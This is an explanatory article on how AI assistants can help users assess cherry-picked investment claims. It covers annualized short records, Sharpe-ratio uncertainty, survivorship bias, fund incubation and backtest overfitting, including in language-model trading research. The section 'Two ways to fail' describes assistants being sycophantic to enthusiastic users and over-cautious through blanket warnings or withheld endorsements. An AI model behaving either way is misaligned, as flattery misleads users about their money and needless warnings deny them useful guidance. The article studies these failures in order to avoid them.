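# How AI Assistants Can Help Users Check Cherry-Picked Investment Returns Without Paternalism

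## What is an assistant being asked when a user shows it an impressive return?

A performance claim is a statement about past or simulated investment returns that a seller uses to persuade someone to buy, subscribe or invest. Some very misleading claims contain no false number. The seller shows the good months and drops the bad ones, or lists the stocks that soared and leaves out the rest. The usual name for this is cherry-picking, and both forms of it appear in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on performance claims. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets.)

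People now take such claims to AI assistants, chat programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that run on large language models. In June 2026, the polling firm Opinium surveyed 836 UK retail investors (people investing their own money) with the Investment Association, the trade body for British fund managers. The survey, *AI and Investing*, found that 54 percent had used AI for information about investing and about 12 percent use it to sense-check their own decisions. The share depends heavily on the question and the country. In a YouGov survey the same month, only 14 percent of 854 Americans who invest without an adviser said they use AI tools to learn about investments.

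Three invented messages give an idea of what these users send.

- The newsletter message: a user pastes in an advertisement for a stock-picking newsletter. It lists five past picks that rose to between four and fifteen times their purchase price. A subscription costs $300 a year. The user has $5,000 to invest and asks whether the newsletter is worth it.
- The app message: a user has found a crypto strategy in a trading app, advertised at 2,700 percent a year. The strategy is three weeks old. The user asks what $2,000 would be worth in a year.
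- The WhatsApp message: a user belongs to a WhatsApp trading group whose leader posts "AI signals", and other members post their profits. The offer to join the paid tier closes tonight. The user asks how to buy crypto and send it before midnight.

The app message copies a real advertisement. According to the SEC (2023), the investment adviser Titan advertised "annualized" results as high as 2,700 percent for its crypto strategy without mentioning that the figure assumed the strategy would perform as well all year as it had in its first three weeks. Titan settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay an $850,000 civil penalty.

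The WhatsApp message is based on a case in the SEC's *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams*. The SEC alleges that a "professor" and an "assistant" ran each investment club, attributed their trade recommendations to AI-generated signals, and steered members to crypto platforms that falsely claimed to have licenses. Bloomberg Law's *Fake Crypto Platforms, WhatsApp Clubs Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2025) reports that the SEC puts the theft at $14 million or more.

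### Reading the numbers

A return is the gain or loss on an investment as a percentage of the money that went in. If $1,000 becomes $1,080, the return is 8 percent. Large percentage returns are easy to misread. A stock that rises to ten times its price has returned 900 percent, and an investor who earns 2,700 percent ends with 28 times the original sum.

US investment advisers who advertise a gross return, before fees, must also show the net return, after fees, as the SEC explains in its guidance on advertisements. A newsletter's advertised returns, however, leave out the subscription price. For the user with $5,000, a $300 subscription costs 6 percent of the account every year, so to break even, the picks have to beat whatever the user would otherwise have bought by about six percentage points. For someone with $100,000, the same subscription costs 0.3 percent, so the right answer about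 the same advertisement may well be different.

Even small recurring fees matter. The SEC's *How Fees and Expenses Affect Your Investment Portfolio* uses the example of $100,000 that grows by 4 percent a year for 20 years. The investment ends at about $208,000 with an annual fee of 0.25 percent and about $179,000 with an annual fee of 1 percent.

Whether a return is good depends on what else the money could have done. A benchmark is a low-cost alternative used to judge the return, usually an index fund of similar risk (a fund that holds all the stocks in a market index, such as the S&P 500). Suppose a user paid for investment advice and their $5,000 grew to $5,600 in a year, a return of 12 percent. If an index fund returned 15 percent over the same year, the user finished $150 behind it, before counting the price of the advice. The benchmark also has to hold the same kind of asset. Comparing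 a crypto strategy with the S&P 500 reveals little about the manager's skill, because most of the gap may come from crypto prices in general. A fairer benchmark would be a plain holding of the main crypto assets over the same period.

Risk is the spread of results an investment may produce, including the bad ones. A fund that gains 50 percent in its first year and loses 40 percent in its second has an average annual return of 5 percent, but it turns $1,000 into $1,500 and then $900. A fund that earned 3 percent in both years would have turned $1,000 into $1,061. Investments with large potential gains usually carry a risk of large losses, which is why the SEC treats a promise of high returns with little or no risk as a classic sign of fraud.

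An annualized return expresses the return over a period as a yearly rate, assuming that gains compound, meaning that they earn gains of their own. For periods longer than a year, this is a harmless and useful way to compare records of different lengths. An investment that doubled in ten years, for example, earned about 7.2 percent a year, which can be compared with the yearly rate from a five-year record. For periods shorter than a year, annualizing assumes returns that haven't happened. If a fund gains 2 percent in one month, its annualized return is 26.8 percent, which assumes that it also gains 2 percent in each of the other eleven months.

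Assuming ordinary compounding, Titan's 2,700 percent annualized return means the strategy must have gained about 21 percent in its three weeks. That is large but not bizarre for crypto. A year holds a little over seventeen three-week periods, so the calculation compounds the gain about seventeen times. If the strategy had gained 10 percent instead, the annualized figure would have been around 420 percent. Roughly halving the three-week gain cuts the headline figure by more than four-fifths, because that figure comes mostly from the repeated compounding.

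The last of these ideas concerns sellers, and it matters most for the newsletter message. A base rate is the share of a whole class that has some property, such as the share of all newsletters that beat an index fund. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 newsletters in every 100 do so after costs, and that all ten could fill an advertisement with five stocks that soared. Suppose 80 of the other 90 could too, since a publisher who recommends dozens of stocks a year will nearly always have a few big winners. The advertisement then rules out only 10 of the 100 newsletters. Ten of the remaining 90 beat the index fund, so the chance that this one does has risen from 10 percent to about 11. The five gains are real, but they barely help a reader choose, because good and bad newsletters can produce the same list.

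### Sound, poor or fraudulent

A seller who advertises an impressive return may be offering a sound product, a poor but legal one, or a fraud. A sound product does roughly what the seller claims, at a fair price, and performs tolerably against its benchmark. A poor one is a real investment, but the buyer should expect to end up with less than the benchmark would have given. In a fraud, the seller intends to take the buyer's money by deceit, and there may be no investment at all.

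*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) used a similar scale in its experiment. The low-risk tier held three ordinary funds, which tracked the S&P 500, bought government bonds, and bought shares from around the world. The middle tier held a peer-to-peer lending platform, a property trust that invests with borrowed money, and a fund of high-yield corporate bonds. The top tier held frauds, ranging from mathematically impossible returns to implausible offers that looked respectable. These tiers don't quite match the distinction here, because risk and quality are separate. A low-risk fund is still a poor purchase if it charges 2 percent a year to copy an index, and a high-yield bond fund with low fees can be a sound purchase for someone who understands how much it can lose.

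Users can't tell which of the three they are looking at just from knowing that a claim is misleading, either. Titan was a real adviser with real strategies, and the SEC objected that its advertisement left out the assumption behind the 2,700 percent figure. A customer might still have done well or badly with the product. The SEC's *Omar Dario Chavez* (2026) instead alleges that a trader lied to potential clients about his average monthly returns and obtained more than $940,000 from at least 16 of them. Clients could not have exposed such a lie by reasoning about selection or short periods, and needed to find out whether the number was true.

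The useful answer therefore depends on the class. Someone looking at a sound product mostly needs to hear that it is sound, and perhaps something about its costs and how long they can leave the money invested. Frightening them off is the expensive mistake here. In cash that earns nothing, $10,000 is still $10,000 after 20 years, while at the SEC's illustrative 4 percent annual return it would have grown to about $21,900 before fees.

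With a poor product, the user needs a comparison. The newsletter's buyer stands to lose the subscription fee and whatever the picks lag the index by. That loss is annoying but limited, and the buyer can usually cancel at the end of the year. There is also time to get facts that could change the verdict, such as the complete list of past recommendations or the size of the account. Reasonable people might subscribe anyway because they enjoy reading about companies.

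Most of that analysis is irrelevant if the investment is a fraud. A fake platform can display any profit its operators like, so comparing the displayed return with a benchmark is useless. The important question is whether the user can get the money back. In the schemes that the SEC describes, victims can't. When they try to withdraw, the group demands a further fee or tax, and after they pay, they lose contact with it. The buyer can lose everything they invested and more tonight, and crypto sent to an unknown wallet is very hard to recover, so the assistant has to advise against paying before it explains why.

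The user can run some checks before anyone has resolved the uncertainty. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, issued the alert *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud* jointly with the SEC and the state and provincial regulators. It lists guaranteed returns, high-pressure selling and unregistered sellers among the warning signs, and points readers to the free official register of investment professionals. If a seller isn't registered, the user has reason to investigate further before paying. Finding the seller's name on the register is weaker evidence, since impostors borrow the names of registered firms, and FINRA advises wariness about guaranteed AI profits even from registered firms.

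On the facts given, the WhatsApp message is very probably about a fraud. The newsletter is more likely poor than fraudulent, and could be fine. The app strategy is the hardest to judge, because nobody can tell much about a three-week-old product from its returns.

### What the user wants to know

One of the three users asked for a verdict, one for a multiplication and one for payment instructions. None asked whether the claim was misleading. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) starts from the observation that the advice people get from language models depends on the questions they ask, and the app message is a clear example. The literal answer, $56,000, is correct arithmetic on the stated rate, but it reinforces the advertiser's pitch.

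*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. It says the model should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants working software, so the model should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. By the same reasoning, the person with $2,000 wants to know what to expect from the investment, and an assistant serves that goal by giving the $56,000 figure and adding that it assumes three good weeks are repeated for a year. An unrequested review of the person's whole finances would be too liberal a reading. The document also lists the user's autonomy, meaning their right to decide matters within their own life, and their long-term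 wellbeing as considerations. In the case of the WhatsApp message, these two briefly conflict.

### Two ways to fail

An assistant can fail a user through sycophancy, which *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) describes as putting agreement with the user's expressed beliefs ahead of correctness. This may happen because developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A user thrilled about a fund might therefore get a softer warning than a neutral user, though in Powdthavee's experiment with seven models, enthusiasm did not weaken the initial warnings about frauds. Users may also give the assistant's agreement too much weight. In *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July 2026 survey by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it, 44 percent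 wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated.

An assistant can also fail by warning about everything. If it responds to every return with a paragraph on risk and a suggestion to consult a professional, it will be right about the WhatsApp group. But a user who gets the same paragraph about an index fund can't tell from it which of the two to avoid. In Anthropic's document, Askell and colleagues write that the risks of over-caution are "just as real to us" as those of harm. Powdthavee's data showed a similar problem. The models endorsed the low-risk products 44.1 percent of the time, compared with 78.3 percent for human participants in the same advisory role. The models issued almost no warnings about those products, so this was reticence more than alarm, but a beginner asking about a plain index fund could reasonably have hoped for an endorsement.

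Making the assistant more or less cautious with every offer reduces one failure but increases the other. To reduce both, the assistant has to work out what kind of offer it is looking at and respond differently to the index fund and the WhatsApp group. Even a correct warning can become paternalism, which is interfering with or steering a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good. For example, repeating a warning can be paternalistic when the user has already seen that the newsletter subscription costs 6 percent of a $5,000 account and wants it anyway.

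## How much can a short run of good returns show?

The user who sent the app message has only three weeks of results, which the advertisement presents as a yearly figure. The example is based on the real case of Titan Global Capital Management, which sold its strategies to ordinary investors through a mobile app and launched Titan Crypto on August 10, 2021. Two years later, Titan became the first firm to settle with the SEC under the agency's amended rule on advertising by investment advisers.

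*5 Takeaways From SEC's First Marketing Rule Action* (Kanter, Monaco and Cruz, 2023) quotes the central paragraph of the SEC's order. The three weeks ran from August 10 to August 31, and the return was 21 percent, as the arithmetic implied. But the SEC also found that the account was "purely hypothetical" and that no actual trading had occurred in it, so no customer had earned that return.

The advertisements left out all of this, along with how likely Titan thought the strategy was to keep up that pace for a year and whether the figure allowed for fees. Readers had to click links labeled "Disclosures" and "Track Record" to learn that the figure came from "short-term results" and assumed a $10,000 account and an investor with an aggressive risk profile. The SEC objected that this information was not "as clear and prominent" as the 2,700 percent.

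Besides the $850,000 penalty, Titan gave up $192,454 plus interest, for a total of $1,050,052, according to the SEC's *Order Authorizing the Transfer to the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025). The order says 19,164 investors received between $13.12 and $4,596.64 each, or about $54 on average. The case also covered Titan's statements about who held clients' crypto, its contract terms and its internal controls, so these payments don't measure what the 2,700 percent figure cost anyone.

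### Twenty-one percent as evidence

The user most needs to know how likely a 21 percent gain in three weeks would be if the strategy had no merit.

That depends on volatility, the standard deviation of returns, which measures how far returns typically are from their average. Suppose the strategy's volatility is 80 percent a year, a plausible figure for crypto. If each week's return is independent of the last, volatility grows with the square root of time, so three-week volatility is 80 percent times √(3/52), or about 19 percent. The gain of 21 percent is roughly one standard deviation. A strategy with an average return of zero would do at least that well in about one three-week period in seven. That frequency would be one in fourteen if annual volatility were 60 percent, and one in five if it were 100 percent.

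A loss of 21 percent would have been about as likely. Annualized the same way, that is a loss of 98 percent, which no firm would advertise.

The gain is still evidence, but very weak evidence. Suppose that one crypto strategy in ten is excellent, averaging 80 percent a year at this volatility, and that the other nine average a zero return. A three-week gain of 21 percent is about a quarter more likely from an excellent strategy than from a worthless one, so it should raise the user's estimate of the chance that this strategy is excellent from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

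The same assumptions give a better estimate than $56,000 of what the $2,000 will be worth after a year. If the strategy has no edge, a standard model of prices gives a two-in-three chance that it will be worth between about $650 and $3,200. The chance of reaching $56,000 is below one in 100,000. Crypto prices move to extremes in both directions more often than this model predicts, so the range is only a rough guide.

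### How long a record has to be

Investors can use the Sharpe ratio to compare records with different volatility. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays), divided by the standard deviation of those returns, usually stated per year. A fund that beats the risk-free rate by 8 percentage points a year with a volatility of 16 percent has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. A ratio computed from a record is only an estimate of the true ratio, just as the share of heads in twenty tosses only estimates a coin's chance of landing heads.

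Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the size of the error, using a result from Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*. The variance of the estimate is approximately

(1 + SR²/2q) / y

where SR is the true yearly ratio, q is the number of returns per year, and y is the number of years. The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake, is the square root of this. With a true ratio of 1 and monthly returns, SR²/2q is 1/24, small enough to ignore. That leaves a variance of 1/y and a standard error of 1/√y, which is 1 after one year, 0.5 after four years and 0.25 after sixteen.

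Statisticians commonly ask for an estimate at least two standard errors above zero, which a worthless strategy reaches by luck about 2 percent of the time. Setting SR equal to 2/√y gives y = 4/SR². A strategy with a true ratio of 1 therefore takes about 4 years to meet this standard, and one with a true ratio of 0.5 takes about 16.

Assuming 80 percent volatility, Titan's three weeks of returns give an estimated Sharpe ratio of about 4.6, which would be exceptional over a decade. Over three weeks, however, the standard error is about 4.2, so the range of two standard errors on either side runs from roughly −4 to 13, which includes the Sharpe ratios of nearly all investment strategies.

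Even a whole stock market needs years of returns to pass this test. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* puts the market's ratio at 0.64, and at that ratio the rule gives nearly ten years. Checking prices more often barely helps, because q appears only in the small term that the calculation ignored. Daily data do help with measuring volatility, which a user could estimate to within about a third of its true value from 21 daily returns. The user could therefore learn that the strategy is very risky long before learning whether it is any good.

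Even four years is often too short. If a manager's true Sharpe ratio is 1, the estimate after four years is as likely to fall below 1 as above it, so a good manager fails the test about half the time. The record has to be about twice as long to give that manager a four-in-five chance of passing. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists ignoring the risk of failing good managers among five common errors.

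| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the ratio equals two standard errors | Years for a four-in-five chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 129 |

Another of their five errors is to read the test result as the probability that the manager has no skill. Suppose again that one manager in ten has a true ratio of 1 and the rest have zero. A manager with an estimated ratio of exactly 1 after four years barely passes the test. The chance that this manager is skilled is about 45 percent, well above the original 10 percent but far below the 98 percent that the misreading implies.

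A ratio above zero doesn't establish skill either, since an index fund should have one too. The newsletter's buyer needs to know whether the picks beat the index fund, and showing that takes longer. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) calculates how many years of monthly returns an investor needs at 95 percent confidence, a slightly looser standard than two standard errors. With an observed ratio of 1, it takes 2.9 years to conclude that the true ratio is above zero, and 11.4 years to conclude that it is above 0.5.

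Some researchers are suitably cautious about short records. For example, *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), which tests investment portfolios built by language models, treats its comparisons as "directional evidence rather than conclusive proof" because the sample is short.

### When the large losses haven't happened yet

These calculations assume that returns are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme results are very rare. Many investments don't behave like this. Some earn small, steady gains for years and then lose a great deal at once.

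López de Prado describes a fund with two years of monthly returns, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 and a few large losses. If returns are assumed to follow a bell curve, confidence that the true ratio is above zero is 98.2 percent. Allowing for the lopsided returns lowers that confidence to 91.3 percent, and the fund would need a third year of returns to raise it back above 95 percent.

That correction works only if the large losses are already in the record. The economist Andrew Lo invented a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that illustrates the problem. As the economics blog Econbrowser recounts, the fund simply sold put options. The buyer of a put pays a fee, and the seller has to compensate the buyer if the market falls below an agreed level. In most months the market doesn't fall that far, and the seller keeps the fee. In a simulation using prices from 1992 to 1999, the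 fund made money every year and multiplied its starting capital more than 25 times. An investor looking only at those returns could not have known how much the fund could lose in a crash.

Real option sellers can have high Sharpe ratios too. *Option Strategies* cites research on a strategy of selling S&P 500 options that had a ratio of 1.19. By the rule above, that strategy would pass the test in under three years. The same paper opens with a letter in which Victor Niederhoffer told investors in his hedge funds that "we did not succeed" this time, after a long period of success.

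Even a ten-year record may not reveal the risk of a rare disaster. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, about 60 percent of ten-year records will contain none. Lo (2001) calculates in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* that estimating such a probability with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data. A user can learn more by asking how the strategy makes money and what would make it lose money.

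Returns aren't independent either, because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026) derive an error formula that allows for this, and show that the usual bell-curve approximation works only if extreme returns are sufficiently rare. Porcu told KUST Review, a university science magazine, that when they aren't, the usual tools are "answering a different question altogether". The standard error of 4.2 is therefore probably too low for a new crypto strategy.

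### Choosing where the record starts

A seller with a longer history can still produce a flattering record by choosing its start date. With dividends reinvested, for example, an investor who bought the S&P 500 at the end of 1999 had lost about 9 percent by the end of 2009. An investor who bought at the end of 2002, after the dot-com crash, had gained about 46 percent by the same date, or 5.5 percent a year. One who bought at the end of 2008 had gained about 26 percent in one year. All three held the same index, so skill doesn't explain the difference in their returns.

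The start date can mislead even if nobody chose it for that purpose. A fund that opened in early 2009 could truthfully advertise excellent returns "since launch" for years afterward. Comparing the fund with its benchmark over the same dates removes most of this effect, because the benchmark also rose in the recovery that followed.

It doesn't remove all of it, since the ranking of two investments can also depend on the dates. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) compares six portfolios over twenty years. The one that the paper calls the Markowitz portfolio, after the economist who founded portfolio theory, has the highest Sharpe ratio over the whole period and in two of the four five-year periods. From 2011 to 2016, however, its ratio was 0.86, while two conventional portfolios with 60 percent in stocks and 40 percent in bonds each reached 0.99. Someone selling either approach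 could find five real years in which it won. (A seller with many records can also pick the best of them, which is a separate problem.)

### Long records go out of date

This standard is arguably impossible to meet. A manager with a true ratio of 0.5 might retire before the sixteen years are up. Even if the manager stays, competitors may copy the fund's strategy, the fund may grow too large for it, or the market may change. The formula applies only if the true ratio stays the same, so a long record may give a precise average of several different situations, none of which still exists. Lo points out that in the summer of 1998, investments that had seemed unrelated suddenly fell together, which made estimates from calmer years a poor guide to the risk.

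Dropping the older years removes stale data, as the objection says, but it also increases the sampling error. With five years of returns, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is still about 0.45, nearly as large as the ratio of 0.5 that the investor is trying to detect. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* reports wide intervals for its Sharpe ratios even with twenty years of data.

For most products a user might ask about, past returns will never be enough to show whether the manager is skilled, so the user has to rely more on facts that don't take years to measure, such as what the product costs.

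## How does selection turn luck into a track record?

A Sharpe ratio two standard errors above zero is decent evidence that a strategy has some merit, provided the seller had only one record to show. It is much weaker evidence if the seller picked the best of fifty records.

An old mail swindle works entirely by this kind of picking. The sender writes to 10,240 people, telling half that the stock market will rise next month and half that it will fall. At the end of the month, the sender drops the 5,120 people who got the wrong prediction and writes to the others, again splitting them in half. The list shrinks to 2,560, then 1,280, and so on. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row, and the sender offers to sell them the eleventh.

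Bailey and colleagues describe the general version, in which the sender starts with x × 2ⁿ names to end with x people who have seen n correct predictions. The campaign above takes 20,460 letters, which would be expensive to send by post but cost almost nothing by email.

Each of the ten recipients can correctly calculate that a guesser has one chance in 1,024 of getting ten calls right, and wrongly conclude that the sender probably wasn't just lucky. That conclusion would be reasonable if the sender had made only those ten predictions. But this sender was certain to end up with ten impressed people whatever the market did, and the eleventh prediction is no more likely to be right than a coin toss.

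Bailey and colleagues suggest demanding a run of successes so long that faking it would cost more than it earns. Twenty correct calls in a row, for example, would require starting with over a million names for each person left at the end. They warn that a mediocre forecaster who wants to look brilliant may still manage a run too long for a pure guesser to fake.

The swindle is well known but may be rare. Virus Bulletin's *Predictions about the prediction scam* (2008), which works through a version with 32 people and sports results, notes that the scam was conspicuously missing from email at the time. It is still a useful model because investment firms can produce similar records without intending fraud.

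### Funds that disappear

Mutual fund companies close funds that do badly or merge them into better ones, and many databases then drop the old records. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group only by the members that lasted. One Morningstar product, for example, reported returns going back to January 1976, but only for funds that still existed at the end of the period.

To measure the error, researchers have to find the funds that no longer exist. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) starts with the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and follows them forward. For funds that merged, the paper uses the merger terms to calculate investors' returns.

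*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers a larger set of 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end, 725 of them had disappeared, and these had trailed the survivors by about 4 percent a year. The average abnormal return, meaning the return left after subtracting what a fund's risk and style would be expected to earn, was about −1.8 percent a year for all funds and about −0.8 percent for the survivors. Someone who looked only at the survivors would have missed more than half of the shortfall.

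Leaving out closed funds inflated average returns by only 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. The error grows because companies tend to close a fund after several bad years rather than one. A one-year sample that leaves out a newly closed fund misses few of its bad returns, since most came before the sample began, but a longer sample misses more of them. Long records are better evidence in other respects, but their averages need more correction for survivorship.

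More recent data show a similar pattern. The fund company Dimensional, in *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, calculates that the median abnormal return of actively managed US stock funds from 1991 to 2020 was −0.84 percent a year among surviving funds and −1.44 percent when closed funds are included.

Leaving out failed funds can also make luck look repeatable. In *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) used numerical examples to show that this omission can make past returns appear to predict future ones. The effect could be strong enough to account for the evidence of predictability that other researchers had reported.

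Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, repeated the simulation. They created 600 funds with equal skill, some with much more variable returns than others, and removed the worst tenth each year. After four years, 393 funds remained, and those in the better half one year tended to do better the next year too. Highly variable funds often finish near the top or the bottom, but those that finished at the bottom had been removed. A survivor with an excellent year was therefore likely to be a variable fund that had never finished in the worst tenth, which made its other years look good too.

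It's less clear how much of the persistence in real funds' performance comes from survivorship. When Hendricks and colleagues sorted the simulated funds into eight groups instead of two, the worst group in one year did better the next year than the groups just above it. In real data the worst group stayed at the bottom, which they took as a sign that some performance does persist in the short run. Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out dead funds made real performance look less persistent. That makes sense if companies close funds only after several bad years, since a survivor that had one bad year has usually recovered from it. So survivorship raises a group's average return fairly reliably, but its effect on whether winners seem to keep winning depends on when companies close losing funds.

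### Funds that start in private

Fund companies can also select funds before the public sees them. In incubation, a company starts several funds with its own money and runs them privately for a few years. It then opens some to the public, along with their records, and closes the rest.

Suppose a company starts ten funds, each with an even chance of beating the index in any year, independently of the others. Each fund has a one in eight chance of beating the index three years in a row. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 74 percent. If one does, the company can advertise a fund that has beaten the index every year since it began.

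Fund incubation lets researchers compare selected records with what buyers got later. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5 percent after adjusting for risk, and that the advantage disappeared once the funds opened to the public. They still attracted more money than other funds when they opened. According to *Watch out for fairy tale returns*, from the Darden School of Business, companies incubated almost a quarter of new funds from 1996 to 2005, the decade Evans studied. One firm incubated about a dozen funds, and one of them returned 30 percent. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its public performance was mediocre.

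An earlier paper, *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009), used regulatory filings to trace the funds that companies had closed without ever offering them to the public. The funds that did open had returned over 13 percentage points a year more than the closed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for risk. Companies seem to have chosen funds by their raw returns, which a fund can raise by taking more risk or by holding whatever kind of stock is rising.

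Selection probably doesn't explain everything here. *Star Creation*, which criticizes incubation as misleading, points out that some companies subsidize their private funds and stop once the public can invest. Companies also don't release only the winners. In *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, Shirley and Stark (2016) found that many released funds had underperformed in incubation, and linked these launches to types of fund that were attracting a lot of money.

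A fairly simple remedy is to ignore the returns from before the public could buy the fund. Evans found that filtering the data by a fund's age, or by the date it got its trading symbol, eliminated the bias, but leaving out small funds did not.

### The best of many backtests

A company has to run private funds for years with real money, whereas a backtest, which simulates what a strategy would have earned on past data, can take a fraction of a second. Researchers can therefore discard far more failures than any fund company could, and Bailey and colleagues calculated how much this exaggerates the performance of the best backtest.

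Suppose a researcher tests N strategies on one year of data, and none of them has any merit. Each true Sharpe ratio is zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 1, so every backtest amounts to a random draw from a bell curve centered on zero. The researcher reports only the largest. Its expected value is approximately

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve that has a share p of all draws below it. For ten strategies, the two points are 1.28 and 1.79, and weighting them by 0.423 and 0.577 gives 1.57. Someone who tries ten worthless strategies should therefore expect the best of them to show a one-year Sharpe ratio of 1.57.

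Ten is a very small search. A strategy with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions, and the expected best of 128 is above 2.6.

More data reduce the problem. With y years of data, the expected maximum shrinks by a factor of √y, as the standard error does. Let S be the ratio that the best worthless strategy should reach over the whole backtest. Solving for y gives the minimum backtest length:

y ≈ (E[max] / S)² < 2 ln N / S²

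Here E[max] is the one-year figure from the first formula, and ln is the natural logarithm. The paper writes the bound as 2 ln N / E[max]², where E[max] stands for the ratio written here as S. With 45 strategies, the one-year figure is 2.24 and its square is 5, so a researcher with five years of data can try about 45 worthless strategies before expecting one to show a ratio of 1. That ratio would pass the test of two standard errors if the strategy were the only one tested.

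| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best ratio with one year of data | Years of data at which the expected best is 1 | Upper bound on those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 | 13.8 |

The required length grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of trials, so a long record protects fairly well against selection among real funds. By the upper bound, a seller would need more than 22,000 worthless strategies before expecting one to show a ratio of 1 over twenty years. No company runs that many funds, but backtesting that many strategies is easy with a computer. Bailey and colleagues stress that the minimum length is necessary but not sufficient, so a backtest that exceeds it can still look good only because of the search.

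The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which real trials rarely are. A rule that buys on the eleventh trading day of each month holds nearly the same positions as one that buys on the twelfth, so testing both gives a researcher fewer than two separate chances to get lucky. Counting them as two overstates how good a result luck alone could produce.

In one of the paper's examples, the researchers generated about four years of random daily prices and tested 8,800 monthly trading rules on them. The rules differed in the day they entered the market, how long they held, how large a loss made them exit, and whether they bet on rising or falling prices. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that didn't account for the other 8,799 rules put the chance that the rule's true ratio was below zero at less than 1 percent, even though the prices were random.

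If the 8,800 rules had been independent, the formula would have predicted a best ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 over four years is what about 100 independent rules would produce. The 100 is a rough figure from a single run, but it suggests that counting versions can greatly exaggerate the size of a search. Bailey and colleagues recommend estimating the number of independent trials statistically, which a buyer can't do without the discarded results.

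In a demonstration in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016), the rule that did best on one stretch of random prices had a ratio of 1.59 there and −0.18 on the next stretch. This is usually called overfitting. The search had fitted the rule to accidents of the first stretch, which didn't recur in the second.

With purely random returns, an overfit strategy should earn about zero on new data, before costs. The 2014 paper argues that it can do worse. In simulations where prices tended to drift back toward a long-run level, strategies that did better in the backtest did worse afterward. This applies to real markets only to the extent that their returns reverse, so zero is probably the better default estimate for a strategy with no merit.

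Bailey and colleagues suspect, though, that when a backtest clearly beats the market, it usually combines a valid insight with some overfitting. Many strategies on sale may therefore have some merit, but buyers should expect lower returns than the backtests show.

### Strategies found by language models

A language model agent can propose, test and revise a strategy dozens of times before a person sees any result. This makes the number of trials matter even more, but researchers rarely report it.

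In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers from a collection on trading with language models. Of these, 75 included a trading test. The median test covered 12 months, and half of the tests deducted no trading costs. Only seven papers adjusted their results for the number of strategies tried. Another 23 reported a number of trials, but 13 of those counted only repeated runs of the same strategy.

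Thirteen papers stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. Over twelve months, the best of about 25 independent, worthless strategies would be expected to match that. The published strategies may still have value. Zhang concludes only that if they were worthless, most of the published evidence couldn't show it. Zhang sells research tools in this field and used language models to classify the papers, but released the classifications and supporting quotations so that others can check them.

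Backtests of language models have another problem besides selection. A model trained on text from 2024 may have learned which stocks rose in 2023, so a backtest on 2023 may partly test its memory. Researchers can avoid this by testing on later data. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such test, on large US stocks from March to July 2025, in which most of the agents failed to beat buying and holding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a 24-day test in which only one of nine models made money. The S&P 500 fell 6.9 percent during that test, so a loss alone doesn't show that a model traded badly. Neither test is long enough to show much about skill.

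Researchers can also test a strategy on earlier years. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) re-tested published strategies across two decades and more than a hundred stocks, including companies that later failed or left the market. Most of the reported advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell.

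In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) had two language models propose up to 100 strategies in a search and recorded every backtest. Gencay then judged the results using the deflated Sharpe ratio, a method that sets a threshold that rises with the number of trials and the spread of their Sharpe ratios. The strategies were also tested on four or nine years of data that the search had never used. No strategy from either model survived, while simple passive investments did.

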